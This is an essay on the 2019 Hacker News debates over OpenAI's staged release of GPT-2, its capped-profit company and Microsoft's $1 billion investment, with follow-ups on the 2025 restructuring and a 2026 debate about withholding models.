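# Hacker News on GPT-2, OpenAI LP and scaling in 2019

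## What did Hacker News argue about in 2019, and what record is left?

Hacker News is a link-sharing and discussion forum that the startup investor Y Combinator runs. Most of its readers are programmers, startup founders and others who work in or near the technology industry. In 2019 they argued repeatedly about OpenAI, then a nonprofit research laboratory in San Francisco. Within six months OpenAI held back a language model called GPT-2 for fear of misuse, set up a company that could take investors' money, and accepted $1 billion from Microsoft. (A language model is a program that learns to predict the next piece of a text, and can therefore also write text.)

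Two other publications from 2019 belong to the same argument. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued that AI methods that exploit growing computing power win out over methods built on human knowledge. Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* was about keeping control of machines more capable than people.

### How the forum works

Paul Graham, one of Y Combinator's founders, started Hacker News in February 2007 as Startup News and renamed it that August. Anyone can read it. A registered user submits a link, other users vote it up, and the votes add up to the submission's points. Comments appear below it, with each reply under the comment it answers. A submission and its comments are called a thread.

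Points alone do not decide where a story appears on the front page. Hacker News explains in its FAQ that the software divides points by a power of the story's age. User flags, anti-abuse software, a filter for overheated discussions and the moderators can then shift the result. *How Hacker News ranking really works* (2013) gives the formula as it stood six years before the OpenAI threads:

score = (points − 1)^0.8 ÷ (age in hours + 2)^1.8 × penalties

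Before penalties, a two-hour-old story with 101 points scores about 3.3. A ten-hour-old story with 401 points scores about 1.4, so it ranks lower despite having four times the votes. One penalty applied to stories with more comments than votes, which is often a sign of a quarrel. The software recalculated a story's rank only when somebody voted for it or when a random check, made every 30 seconds, picked it from the top 50, so a story could stay in the wrong place for minutes.

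Readers can vote down comments but not stories, and only once they have 501 karma, which is roughly the votes their own posts have collected. Flagging a bad comment takes 30 karma, and enough flags hide it from ordinary readers. Moderators review the flags and, as Y Combinator's *An Update on Hacker News* explains, take the privilege away from people who misuse it.

### Y Combinator, Sam Altman and OpenAI

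Y Combinator, which owns Hacker News, had close ties to OpenAI. Sam Altman became president of Y Combinator in 2014 and co-founded OpenAI in December 2015, with Elon Musk as his co-chair. The founding announcement listed YC Research, Y Combinator's nonprofit research arm, and Jessica Livingston, a Y Combinator co-founder, among the donors who together pledged $1 billion. It did not give the amount each donor pledged.

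OpenAI was also recruiting among the sort of people who read the forum. In Y Combinator's *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros*, an interview about OpenAI's programs for playing video games, Altman asked how long a good engineer with no AI experience would need to become useful at OpenAI. Greg Brockman, another OpenAI founder, answered that such a person could be productive "from day one".

When the GPT-2 thread ran in February 2019, Altman was president of Y Combinator, which owned the forum, and had co-founded OpenAI. He stepped down from Y Combinator in March, before the Microsoft thread in July, and became chief executive of the new company OpenAI announced that month. His roles could have affected how moderators treated the threads, though Graham had denied in 2013 that the site favored Y Combinator's startups. The surviving copies contain plenty of hostility to OpenAI, including accusations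 of bad faith, which is some evidence that moderators did not protect it. The evidence is weak because a copy of a thread does not show what moderators removed before someone made it.

In many of the hostile comments, people judged OpenAI by its own earlier statements. In 2015 its founders had said they would work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", encourage researchers to publish, and share any patents with the world. Musk, the best-known founder, left the board in February 2018, as OpenAI (2019) noted when it announced OpenAI LP.

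The charter that OpenAI published in April 2018 was more guarded about openness. In it, OpenAI promised to spread the benefits of artificial general intelligence (AGI) widely, defining AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It also promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. But it warned that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". Readers who remembered only the 2015 announcement would have taken the events of 2019 as a reversal. OpenAI had given notice in the charter that it would publish less, but not that it would take a billion dollars from Microsoft. *Fortune*, like commenters on Hacker News, drew the contrast with OpenAI's founding, in the headline *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*,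 two days after the Microsoft deal (Kahn, 2019).

### What GPT-2 was

GPT-2 had one training task, which was to predict the next word. More exactly, it worked with tokens, which are words or fragments of words, from a vocabulary of 50,257. For a text made of tokens s₁ to sₙ, a model of this kind computes

p(text) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

that is, the probability of each token given everything before it, all multiplied together. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, so that real text comes out as more probable. To write, the program picks a token from among the likely ones, adds it to the text and repeats the step. GPT-2 could take account of up to 1,024 tokens at a time.

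*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the technical paper on GPT-2, describes how Radford, Wu and colleagues collected training text from web pages linked on the forum Reddit, keeping links with a score of at least three. After they removed duplicates and all of Wikipedia, they had about 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text. They used this text to train four models with 117 million, 345 million, 762 million and 1.5 billion parameters. The name GPT-2 properly belongs to the largest, although people soon used it for all four.

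Specialists were interested in how steadily the results improved as the models got larger. On LAMBADA, where the model must guess the last word of a passage that people can finish only with a good deal of context, the smallest model was right 46% of the time and the largest 63%. The previous record was 59%, and people score above 95%. The largest model beat the previous best results on seven of eight language-modeling benchmarks without training on them. It could also summarize, translate and answer questions to some degree without being trained to do so, but it was still well behind specialized systems at these tasks.

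Most people on Hacker News responded to GPT-2's writing. The sample they passed around began with a human-written prompt about scientists who find a herd of English-speaking unicorns in a valley in the Andes. GPT-2 continued it as a news story, quoting an invented biologist named Pérez at the University of La Paz. Discussing the unicorns' possible origins, Pérez says, "In South America, such incidents seem to be quite common." One commenter thought the story proved that the model knew South America had to do with Argentina, the Andes and La Paz. This slightly overstates what the model showed, since the prompt had already mentioned the Andes.

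OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the announcement of 14 February, openly described some limits of such samples. Staff had picked them by hand. The model produced reasonable text about half the time on subjects common in the training data, and did worse on technical ones. It sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. A commenter who read a numbered batch of samples reported, among other things, a recipe for rice and beans that turned into 40 steps for updating an Xbox.

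OpenAI published only the smallest model that day. It withheld the weights of the larger models, which are the trained parameter values that anyone with the file can use to run and modify a model. It then released the larger versions one at a time until November, an approach it called staged release.

### The year's threads

Plushcap's *OpenAI on HN* lists 41 submissions of OpenAI's pages to Hacker News in 2019, with the points each received. The table shows the relevant ones, plus MuseNet, a program that composes music, for comparison.

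| Date of submission | OpenAI page | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | GPT-2 announced, smallest model released | 426 |
| 11 March | OpenAI LP, the new "capped-profit" company | 269 |
| 25 April | MuseNet | 814 |
| 4 May | Second-smallest GPT-2 model released | 234 |
| 22 July | Microsoft invests $1 billion | 1,119 |
| 20 August | GPT-2 six-month follow-up | 160 |
| 19 September | Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences | 71 |
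| 5 November | Full GPT-2 released | 266 |
| 21 November | Safety Gym | 78 |

The announcement of Microsoft's investment in OpenAI drew more points than the four GPT-2 release pages' combined total of 1,086. An earlier page about the companies' partnership, "OpenAI and Microsoft", drew only 162 points in November 2016.

The two lowest scores may not mean that readers did not care about safety research. Safety Gym was a set of simulated environments for testing whether a program can learn a task without breaking safety rules along the way. The September paper was about training a language model on people's judgments of its output, an approach OpenAI later used to make ChatGPT. Together they drew 149 points, while a policy paper on why AI companies need to cooperate on safety got 2.

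Earlier years fit that reading less well. "Concrete AI Safety Problems" has 221 points in Plushcap's *OpenAI on HN* for 2016, and "Preparing for Malicious Uses of AI" has 330 in the 2018 list, well above the charter's 238. Both described a broad problem that any programmer could follow, whereas Safety Gym was a tool for specialists. I would guess that the difference in format matters at least as much as the subject, but a handful of threads is too few to be sure.

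Luck also affects a story's score. Users submitted the GPT-2 announcement three times under the same title. One submission got 426 points, another on the same day got 20, and a third in March got 8. The page was the same each time, so the gap must come from timing, early votes and the fact that people had already seen it. Stories have no downvote, so a point means only that a reader thought the link deserved attention. Someone alarmed by the Microsoft deal and someone delighted by it would both have upvoted the story. Hacker News also filters overheated discussions, so a thread that turns into a fight can drop off the front page and stop collecting votes.

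Plushcap covers only OpenAI's own pages, so it has no figures for *The Bitter Lesson* or *Human Compatible*. It also omits threads about OpenAI that started from someone else's article, such as a long one on an outside replication of GPT-2. HN Books' *Hacker News Comments on Human Compatible*, an independent index, lists one comment on Russell's book. The commenter cites the book, without typing its title, to show that scientists do worry about AI. The index therefore seems to match links to booksellers, and would miss comments that only named the book. Its count is a minimum and is weak evidence of how widely the forum discussed Russell.

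### What the surviving copies leave out

The surviving copies of the February thread on GPT-2, the replication thread and the November thread on the full model have no user names or indentation, so it is often unclear who is answering whom. Ten comments making the same complaint might come from ten people or from two people having a long argument.

In the February copy, a commenter asks an "insider" where text generation will be in five or ten years. The insider's real answer, if there was one, is missing, and the question is followed by several paragraphs about kale, cages and animal blood that read like the output of a language model. Commenters pasted in samples throughout the thread, and because the copy has no names or layout, a reader has to guess which passages a person wrote and which a program generated.

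Articles also changed while people were discussing them. In the replication thread, commenters disagreed about whether the work had cost $50,000 or $500,000, and one said the article's writers had deleted a detail that was there the night before.

Other websites have a few records of who took part. A commenter on *Microsoft invests 1b$ in OpenAI* (EdoArad, 2019), a post on a forum for effective altruists, recommended Brockman's answers in a Hacker News thread. OpenAI's side of the argument therefore appeared on Hacker News as well as in its official announcements.

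The threads record only the views of people who chose to comment, so they don't show how many readers sided with OpenAI. An argument can be good or bad whatever its popularity, so it also matters how much the commenters knew. The programmer Dan Luu writes in *HN: the good parts* that, on subjects Luu knows well, "the vast majority of comments are pretty clearly wrong", and many are needlessly mean. Yet Luu has found no public forum with better technical commentary, because the rare well-informed comment usually rises to the top. This is one reader's impression of the forum in general, not of the OpenAI threads. It suggests that comments near the top of a thread deserve some extra attention, though Luu also warns that the top comment is often "reasonable sounding but totally incorrect".

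## Was holding back GPT-2 a precaution or publicity?

OpenAI said it withheld the full model because people might use it to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online, automate abusive posts, and produce spam and phishing messages. In the February announcement, OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. Its staff knew that some researchers could build a copy, but they expected that withholding the weights, training code and data would limit how many organizations did so at first and give everyone else time to discuss the consequences.

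In its February post, OpenAI promised only to discuss its release strategy again in six months, not to publish the larger models. It began using the term "staged release" in May, when it released the second model. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) treats this as a change of position. In OpenAI's full report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) describe staged release as the approach from the start. The wording of the February post fits the magazine's account better.

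| Date in 2019 | Parameters of the model released | What OpenAI published or shared with it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 117 million | Technical paper, code for generating text |
| Early May | 345 million | Sample texts from all four models; access to the two larger models for research partners |
| 20 August | 762 million | A standard legal agreement for sharing models, first version of the full report |
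| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

From August, OpenAI listed the same four models as having 124 million, 355 million, 774 million and 1,558 million parameters. The partners were research groups at four institutions, including Cornell University and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies. They either received a model under a non-commercial agreement or used one to generate text through a secure interface.

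### The publicity charge

Critics outside Hacker News put this charge most bluntly. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, called the announcement a fear-mongering publicity stunt. The Next Web quoted the language researcher Matt Gardner, who complained that journalists had seen the large model but no researcher he knew of had. His complaint seems fair, because a journalist can pass on astonishing samples but can't easily test how typical or dangerous they are. The digital-rights group EFF objected that OpenAI had published a bullet-point list of risks but no rigorous assessment for outsiders to examine.

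In the May thread on Hacker News, one commenter accused OpenAI of fiddling with the release to escape blame for a model it knew would do harm. Another thought its staff meant well but were "incredibly naive". A third suggested that OpenAI might be an imperfect ally and asked the cynics to consider the alternatives. That commenter pointed to Facebook's small donation to AI ethics research and Google's failed ethics panel.

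In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, Jeremy Howard (2019) answered the academics who saw nothing new in the model. He had helped develop the methods behind such models and agreed that GPT-2 was mostly a bigger version of its predecessor. But he wrote that every layperson he had told about it was stunned, and that people often take a danger seriously only once somebody has shown it is possible.

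A public warning only works if people hear it, so the press coverage doesn't prove that OpenAI's concern was insincere. Solaiman and colleagues say openly that one purpose of the delay was to give the public time to get used to mistrusting what they read. But they also blame the media coverage for discussions of how to misuse GPT-2, which OpenAI found when it monitored forums with a history of spreading disinformation. The people involved showed little technical understanding, and the discussions had died down by mid-May.

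### Who could rebuild it?

Another commenter in May argued that withholding the model was pointless because governments were already behind much of the fake news and could surely build something as good. Howard's cost estimate supports the claim that they could build it. OpenAI's previous model, GPT, took a month to train on eight graphics processors, and GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters, so Howard assumed 80 processors for a month. Amazon rented out a server with eight for $7.34 an hour, or about $5,300 a month, so ten servers would cost roughly $50,000. Howard doubled this to $100,000 to allow for trial and error. A buyer willing to wait ten months could train the model with about $20,000 of equipment.

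That is very little for a foreign power, which Howard thought the likeliest abuser, but a lot for a small group. A commenter in the May thread wrote that running a propaganda department used to take a government or a large news organization, and that it would now be within reach of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for trolling. Withholding the model could therefore do something about trolls but very little about states. It would also keep the model from volunteers who might build defenses with it. Howard compared publishing without warning to a zero-day, a security flaw that attackers can exploit before anyone can fix it, and did not want AI researchers to accept that as normal. Howard's answer to whether OpenAI should release the model was "Frankly, I don't know."

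Howard expected replicating GPT-2 to take at least a couple of months. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated it, though none had yet published a full-size model.

Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, announced a copy of the full model and then decided in June not to release it. A commenter quoted Leahy's reasons at length in *OpenAI says its new model GPT-2 is too dangerous to release* (surprisetalk, 2026), a Hacker News thread of 8 April 2026. The day after the announcement, Leahy talked for an hour with Jack Clark, Alec Radford and Jeff Wu of OpenAI and learned that OpenAI had debated the decision internally far more than its blog post suggested, but still planned to release the model. Leahy eventually decided against it because of the precedent it would set. Leahy did not want to encourage lone individuals to override other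 researchers' reasonable safety concerns, because one day the model in question might be much more dangerous.

Leahy's copy was also much weaker than the original. Its perplexity on WikiText-2, a measure of how badly a model predicts Wikipedia text, was 43.79, compared with 18.67 for GPT-2, and Leahy doubted that it was as dangerous as even the smallest GPT-2. Leahy's decision to withhold it therefore kept little out of circulation, and Leahy called it a mostly symbolic gesture. It is still decent evidence that OpenAI's staff were sincere, because Leahy had good reason to be suspicious and ended up believing them.

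Leahy was not the only outsider to hold back. In the same 2026 thread, the user yaroslavvb recalled training a language model with Ben Mann and wanting to publish the weights as a kind of "GPT-2.5", until friends at OpenAI pushed them to keep the weights closed.

Researchers at Brown University published a model similar to GPT-2, partly to show it could be done. One of them, Vanya Cohen, told MIT Technology Review in late August that withholding slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because models like GPT-2 were the best tools for detecting the text such models generate. The Brown model was available more than two months before OpenAI released the full GPT-2. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that secrecy was no longer workable once OpenAI had described the method and published smaller versions.

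### What happened to "Open"?

One commenter wrote in May that OpenAI's whole purpose had been to give everyone roughly equal access to AI before Facebook or Google took over, so not publishing was "weird". OpenAI replied that it had already warned in its charter that it would publish less for safety reasons. Another commenter pointed out that OpenAI's partners had the larger models and could work on detection in the meantime. EFF wanted access extended to academics in general.

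*OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, an essay in The Gradient by Stanford researcher Hugh Zhang, made the fullest case for releasing GPT-2. Zhang argued that AI had advanced quickly because researchers could build on each other's code and check each other's claims, and that if such an influential laboratory stopped sharing, others might follow. Zhang would have accepted a short delay for a risky model if OpenAI committed to a release date.

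On GPT-2 itself, the disagreement between Zhang and OpenAI turned out to be only about months of delay and the lack of a set date. Zhang's worry about the precedent has held up better. OpenAI offered GPT-3, its next large language model, through an online service. It later explained that this brought in money for research and let it cut off abusers, which it could not do after publishing weights. Commenters in the 2026 thread worked out that OpenAI's next open language model after GPT-2, gpt-oss, came about six years later. In early 2025, Sam Altman wrote on Reddit that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on releasing weights, though he added that not everyone at the company agreed (quoted in Willison, 2025).

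### Is machine-written propaganda worse than the old kind?

A commenter wrote in May that people have lied since they became human and printed lies since they had printing presses, and that readers can still check where a story comes from. Zhang made a fuller version of this argument, saying that governments must restrict destructive technologies such as nuclear weapons because they hurt people whatever they believe, while deceptive technologies lose much of their power once people know about them. Stalin could erase enemies from photographs because few people knew that photographs could be altered, whereas Photoshop did society little harm because everybody knows what it does. By this reasoning, the best protection against GPT-2 was to let everyone play with it.

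In the best reply in the May thread, a commenter argued that a person can often see at a glance that a picture is wrong, but may have to read several paragraphs of generated text, or look through everything else its supposed author has written, before noticing a problem. The commenter called this "a denial-of-service attack on human comprehension", after the method of disabling a website by flooding it with requests. Knowing that fakes exist doesn't help much, since readers still have to spend time checking. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, which the magazine published as the opposing case, adds that fake news never had to be consistent or convincing, as long as it repeated roughly what the headline said.

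Others in the May thread argued over whether anyone could stop such models at all. One compared humanity to people in a car heading for a cliff, who should at least try the brakes, and another replied that it had no brakes. A more modest suggestion was to publish each system about six months behind the state of the art, so that people would know what was possible before everyone could do it. OpenAI ended up doing something close to this.

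Commenters could test the full model once it came out in November. One gave it the start of a passage asking whether "borrow checking", the Rust programming language's method of catching memory errors, was unique to Rust. GPT-2's continuation was instead about an invented Rust library called RustBinder, and included a fake GitHub link. The person who tried this was unimpressed. Another commenter found the text meaningless but hard to tell from the real thing at a glance, and a third compared it to a middle manager dodging a technical question.

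A second commenter posted an invented biography of the Korean climber Jain Kim and asked whether anyone who wasn't into climbing could tell it was fake. In it she climbs five 8,000-meter peaks in the Swiss Alps within 24 hours, and K2 is both in China and the third-highest mountain in Europe. Several people said they could tell and listed the errors, starting with the Alps having no peak close to 8,000 meters. The commenter replied that plenty of adults don't know that. One reader admitted suspecting that the text needed checking but not bothering to check it, which was the weakness the May commenter had described.

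GPT-2 failed in a similar way on specialist text. Given the first two sentences of a real abstract on yeast genetics, it continued with fluent scientific prose about genes that do not exist.

### The credibility score

OpenAI had better evidence than anecdotes. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell first showed people news stories hand-picked from GPT-2's output. In one group, 72% found them credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. For a second study, they replaced the human selection with a script that screened out obvious faults, and combined separate ratings of clarity, accuracy and believability into one score. In November, OpenAI reported scores of 6.07 out of 10 for the 345-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 762-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the largest.

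OpenAI treated the small last increase in the score as a reason to release the full model. The small increase equally suggests that most of the risk, as far as this score measures it, was already public by August. Solaiman and colleagues report that the scores were so close because the larger models' greater accuracy mattered less to readers than believability, and readers who noticed mistakes often explained them away.

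A commenter in November argued that a credibility score of 6.91 was too low for convincing fake news and that everyone was worrying about the wrong thing. The commenter said even the smaller models could write comments of one to three sentences, and a flood of those could change what the public seemed to think about an issue and draw real people into the argument. Another commenter added that companies and journalists use software to measure opinion from such comments, so the flood could mislead them too.

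The first step of this argument is weak because OpenAI's November post gave no score for real articles on the same scale, so nobody could tell whether 6.91 was low. The second step is stronger, and it counts against the staged release, because by May at the latest OpenAI had published models good enough to write short comments. Detection was also weakest for short comments. OpenAI's detector recognized text from the full model about 95% of the time, but Solaiman and colleagues found that its accuracy passed 90% only when texts reached around 70 English words, which is longer than most short comments.

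Even a detector with 95% accuracy would be wrong about most of the comments it flags if few comments are machine-written. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 comments are machine-written and the detector correctly classifies 95% of each kind. It would flag 95 machine-written comments and 495 human ones. OpenAI estimated in August that a working system would need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy, and recommended combining detectors with human judgment and data about accounts, such as how fast they post.

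### Did anyone misuse it?

By November, OpenAI had found "no strong evidence of misuse". Its staff divided possible abusers into unskilled people, moderately skilled programmers, and well-resourced groups such as those working for states. They saw people discussing the use of GPT-2 for spam and phishing but no sign that anyone was writing the code, and concluded that the threat from the less skilled was less immediate than they had thought. State-backed groups were much harder to observe, and Solaiman and colleagues knew that several governments had experimented with language models.

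The Middlebury researchers trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing, and showed that a determined group could get fairly consistent propaganda from it for each ideology. A commenter in November objected that propaganda isn't effective if it only repeats what believers already think. Someone replied that it might be meant to rile up the base.

The monitoring can't show whether the delay was necessary. The public had only the smaller models for most of the nine months, so a lack of misuse could mean either that the precaution worked or that there was little danger. The Brown model makes the second explanation somewhat likelier, because it was similar and had been public since August, and OpenAI still had no strong evidence of misuse in November, though two months is a short test.

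OpenAI also wanted to start a debate about when to publish, and it clearly succeeded. The Allen Institute for AI released its own text generator, Grover, in stages. Its chief executive, Oren Etzioni, praised OpenAI's intentions to MIT Technology Review but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Chip Huyen, an engineer at the chipmaker Nvidia, thought the staged release was of little use because the model was so easy to copy, but that it might set a valuable precedent.

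### The argument returns in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model whose hacking abilities it considered too dangerous for general release, and gave only selected organizations access. Within hours a Hacker News user posted *Slate*'s 2019 article about GPT-2, and users resumed the old argument about whether holding back a model is a precaution or publicity.

Many commenters treated GPT-2 as the first in a long line of false alarms. One said it could barely write grammatical sentences. Another had trained it on US government purchasing rules, but in a demonstration to an agency's finance chief, its document about janitorial services veered off into Trump, Russia and the CIA. Some made the same charge about Mythos, arguing that a company that wanted to sell to big corporations would naturally say its product was too dangerous for anyone else. A commenter on *Trusted access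 for the next era of cyber defense* (surprisetalk, 2026), a thread six days later about OpenAI's own restricted program, summed up that announcement as promising a "really scary next model".

OpenAI's defenders pointed to "AI slop", the mass of low-quality generated text and images online. One wrote that everyone had laughed at the warning in 2019, and that people still said OpenAI had been wrong even now that slop was everywhere. Another commenter recalled that GPT-2, with some effort, could already produce endless pages good enough to fool a search engine. When a skeptic answered that most content had always been bad, someone replied that garbage used to take human time to produce. Commenters had made the same argument about volume in May 2019, but these had seven more years of experience to draw on.

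The commenters were mostly going by what they saw online, but their experience supports OpenAI's forecast that generated text would become cheap to produce and readers would need to be warier. It does much less to justify withholding GPT-2. Much stronger models produce today's slop, and companies, including OpenAI, offer those models to the public. A nine-month delay in 2019 could not have prevented that. One commenter thought the real grievance was that people remembered OpenAI calling a model too dangerous to release and then releasing it.

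GPT-2 is also an imperfect guide to Mythos. As a commenter noted, OpenAI was deciding in 2019 whether to publish weights, which nobody can take back, while Anthropic was deciding whom to let use a model that stayed on computers it controlled. Nobody in 2019 could measure how much harm fake text would do, but a tester can check whether a model finds a flaw in a program and writes working code to exploit it, and the program's makers can repair the flaw during the delay. Slashdot's *OpenAI To Limit New Model Release On Cybersecurity Fears* (2026) quotes a security specialist who likened such staggered releases to the way security companies disclose software flaws. Howard had made the same comparison in 2019, although people's tendency to believe fake stories could not be patched like a software flaw.

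## Could OpenAI take investors' money and keep its mission?

On 11 March 2019, less than a month after holding back GPT-2, OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, a new company that could take investors' money and now employed most of OpenAI's staff. It was a limited partnership, in which investors share the profits and a general partner, in this case the original nonprofit, runs the business.

OpenAI said that the most dramatic AI systems used the most computing power, and that it had decided to grow much faster than planned. It expected to spend billions of dollars on cloud computing, supercomputers and staff. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wrote in a Reddit comment quoted by TechCrunch that OpenAI could not stay at the cutting edge "without us massively increasing our compute investment". By October, Sam Altman was saying that OpenAI would need more capital than any nonprofit had ever raised.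 For comparison, Fortune (2019) noted that the charity United Way raised $4.6 billion a year.

### The rules of the capped-profit company

The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Only a minority of board members could hold a financial stake in it at a time, and only members without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including any decision to pay investors. Investors and employees also signed papers accepting that OpenAI's charter came first, even if it cost them their whole stake.

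Reid Hoffman sat on the board, and his charitable foundation was one of the first investors. OpenAI did not explain in the announcement whether a foundation's stake counted as its founder's under the rules.

OpenAI negotiated a cap on returns with each investor. In the first round the cap was 100 times the investment, and OpenAI expected to set lower ones later. If an investor puts in an amount I, and the stake would return R without a cap, then

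investor's return = the smaller of R and 100 × I

nonprofit's share = R − investor's return

If a $10 million stake would return $1.5 billion without a cap, the investor gets $1 billion and the nonprofit gets $500 million. If the same stake returns $900 million, the investor keeps all of it, because the cap only affects returns above $1 billion.

### Was 100 times a cap at all?

TechCrunch used the same $10 million stake to explain why some people thought the structure was "limited" in name only, and suggested that a cap of 10 or 20 times might have been enough. With a cap of 10 times, the nonprofit would get $1.4 billion of the $1.5 billion.

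Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chairman, defended the plan in the Hacker News thread. *Thoughts on the OpenAI Strategy*, an essay drafted in 2021, quotes his central claim that if OpenAI did create AGI, it would create "orders of magnitude more value than any existing company". In 2019 the most valuable companies were worth about $1 trillion each. Two orders of magnitude more is $100 trillion, which is more than the world economy produced in a year. Even several hundred billion dollars for investors would be a small fraction of that, and nearly all the rest would go to the nonprofit.

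Brockman's reply depends on OpenAI building AGI and being able to charge a lot for it. If several companies have AGI, competition could pass most of the value on to customers, leaving less profit to reach the nonprofit. The cap also has to stay in place until the profits arrive. The reply doesn't cover the case where OpenAI earns a great deal from ordinary products before it has AGI. Investors could then take most of the profit without reaching their caps.

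The reply also strengthens another objection, that if almost all the wealth from AGI goes to one nonprofit, a handful of people decide what happens to it. *Thoughts on the OpenAI Strategy* argues that in practice these would be Altman, other senior staff and perhaps the board, whereas profits from an AGI built by Google's laboratory DeepMind would at least go to all of Google's shareholders. The essay describes OpenAI's people as "pretty altruistic" and unlikely to get AGI with a decisive lead, but reports finding no account of how a nonprofit would spend a large part of the world's economy. It was fair to ask for one, because OpenAI had promised in its charter not to let AGI "unduly concentrate power".

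Alex Irpan described the two camps in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, a post he wrote the day after the announcement and kept mostly private until 2020. Critics felt betrayed because OpenAI was supposed to be above the pressures on ordinary companies. Supporters mostly thought there was a serious chance (at least 5%) of AGI in the near future, and saw investors' money as a necessary evil. Irpan thought supporters kept explaining OpenAI's reasoning to critics who already understood it but didn't think OpenAI believed it.

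Irpan, who put the chance of AGI by 2045 at 10%, concluded "yeah okay, let's see where this goes". In hindsight, the most useful of the critics' questions Irpan reported was what would stop OpenAI from sliding further from its mission. If it could change from a nonprofit to a capped-profit company, why couldn't it later raise the cap from 100 times investors' money to 1,000 times?

Irpan predicted that either AGI would come soon and OpenAI would have needed the money, or AGI wouldn't come soon and the investors would get nothing back. Like Brockman's reply, this forecast left out the possibility that OpenAI could build a very profitable business on the way to AGI.

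### The Microsoft deal

The first change came within 19 weeks. In March OpenAI had said it was working on technology, "not commercial products", and hoped to work out how to make a return "only once we've created safe AGI". On 22 July OpenAI (2019) announced that Microsoft was investing $1 billion, would become its exclusive cloud provider and would build AI supercomputers with it. OpenAI still didn't want to build a product, saying this would change its focus. Instead it would license some of its "pre-AGI" technology, with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling it.

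Brockman told Kahn by email that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license anything, and would refuse if a license went against the mission. Microsoft held a large minority stake and had not yet used its right to a seat on the nonprofit's board. The 100x cap on returns did not apply to Microsoft because it was not a first-round investor, and OpenAI would not disclose Microsoft's cap.

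Brockman answered questions in the Hacker News thread on the deal under the username gdb. A commenter on EdoArad's post summarized one of his answers as being that OpenAI might keep more of its technology private or for commercial use, with "a very soft maybe" on publishing it eventually. The commenter expected OpenAI to focus more on commercial work and worried that safety would get a smaller share of its resources.

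Another commenter on the same post guessed that Microsoft would get much of its billion back when OpenAI bought computing time on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Both companies were open about this. According to *I spent $1 billion and all I got was a Rubik's cube* (Boykis, 2019), Brockman said on Hacker News that OpenAI would spend a lot on Microsoft's cloud. *Microsoft invests $1 billion in OpenAI* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told *The New York Times* much the same and added that Microsoft might pay out the money over a decade or more.

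Some of Microsoft's investment may have been Azure credits rather than cash. The Information later saw internal data showing that OpenAI had brought Azure hardly any revenue, because the deal included so many credits that OpenAI could train its models practically for free. The credits were useful to OpenAI because it wanted computing power, but it could not spend them with a cheaper supplier, and they probably cost Microsoft less than their face value.

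So the doubters were right about where the money would go, but OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft mattered more for the mission than the accounting did. Boykis found it hard to see how OpenAI could avoid "getting pulled into whatever Microsoft wants it to do", and imagined it doing military work and making a stream of attention-grabbing announcements.

The hardest test of the nonprofit's control came in November 2023, when its board used the power that the 2019 structure gave it and fired Altman. Microsoft had no vote on the board, but it offered to hire OpenAI's staff. Most of them threatened to leave, and Altman was back within days. The nonprofit kept its legal control but could not use it against the wishes of both the staff and the main investor.

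### The end of the cap

OpenAI lowered the cap for later investors, as it had said it would. Altman said in 2021 that it was down to a single-digit multiple. A Hacker News commenter who summarized the record of Elon Musk's lawsuit in 2026 said Microsoft's returns were capped at 20 times its first $1 billion and six times the $2 billion and $10 billion that followed, a total of $92 billion. According to press reports in 2023, the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025, though OpenAI did not confirm this. At that rate a cap would double in about four years, and a cap of 100 times would indeed reach 1,000 times in less than 13.

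In May 2025 OpenAI announced that it would drop the caps and give everyone ordinary stock. The nonprofit would stay in control, which reversed an earlier plan. OpenAI said capped profit had made sense when one AGI effort might dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies".

Commenters on *Evolving OpenAI's Structure (2025)*, the Hacker News thread about the plan, mostly discussed that sentence. One took it as a sign that OpenAI's leaders no longer expected a winner-take-all market. The user phreeza answered that OpenAI would say so whatever it believed, because the argument justified removing the cap and calmed antitrust regulators. Others read it as an admission that OpenAI was not close to self-improving AGI, or suspected that its leaders wanted to cash in while its valuation was high. mandevil pointed out that spending $9 billion to earn $4 billion is much harder to defend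 if no company will win the whole market.

OpenAI's explanation is hard to reconcile with Brockman's 2019 reply, which depended on one company earning an enormous profit. It is also an odd reason to remove a cap, because if competition keeps profits low, investors never reach the cap and lose nothing by leaving it in place. Removing it helps them only if they might exceed it, and by 2025 that was quite possible for investors whose returns were capped at about six times their investment.

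The new structure took effect on 28 October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the company became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation. A public benefit corporation must advance its stated mission and consider the interests of everyone it affects. This requirement is weaker than the 2019 agreements, which always put the charter before investors' returns.

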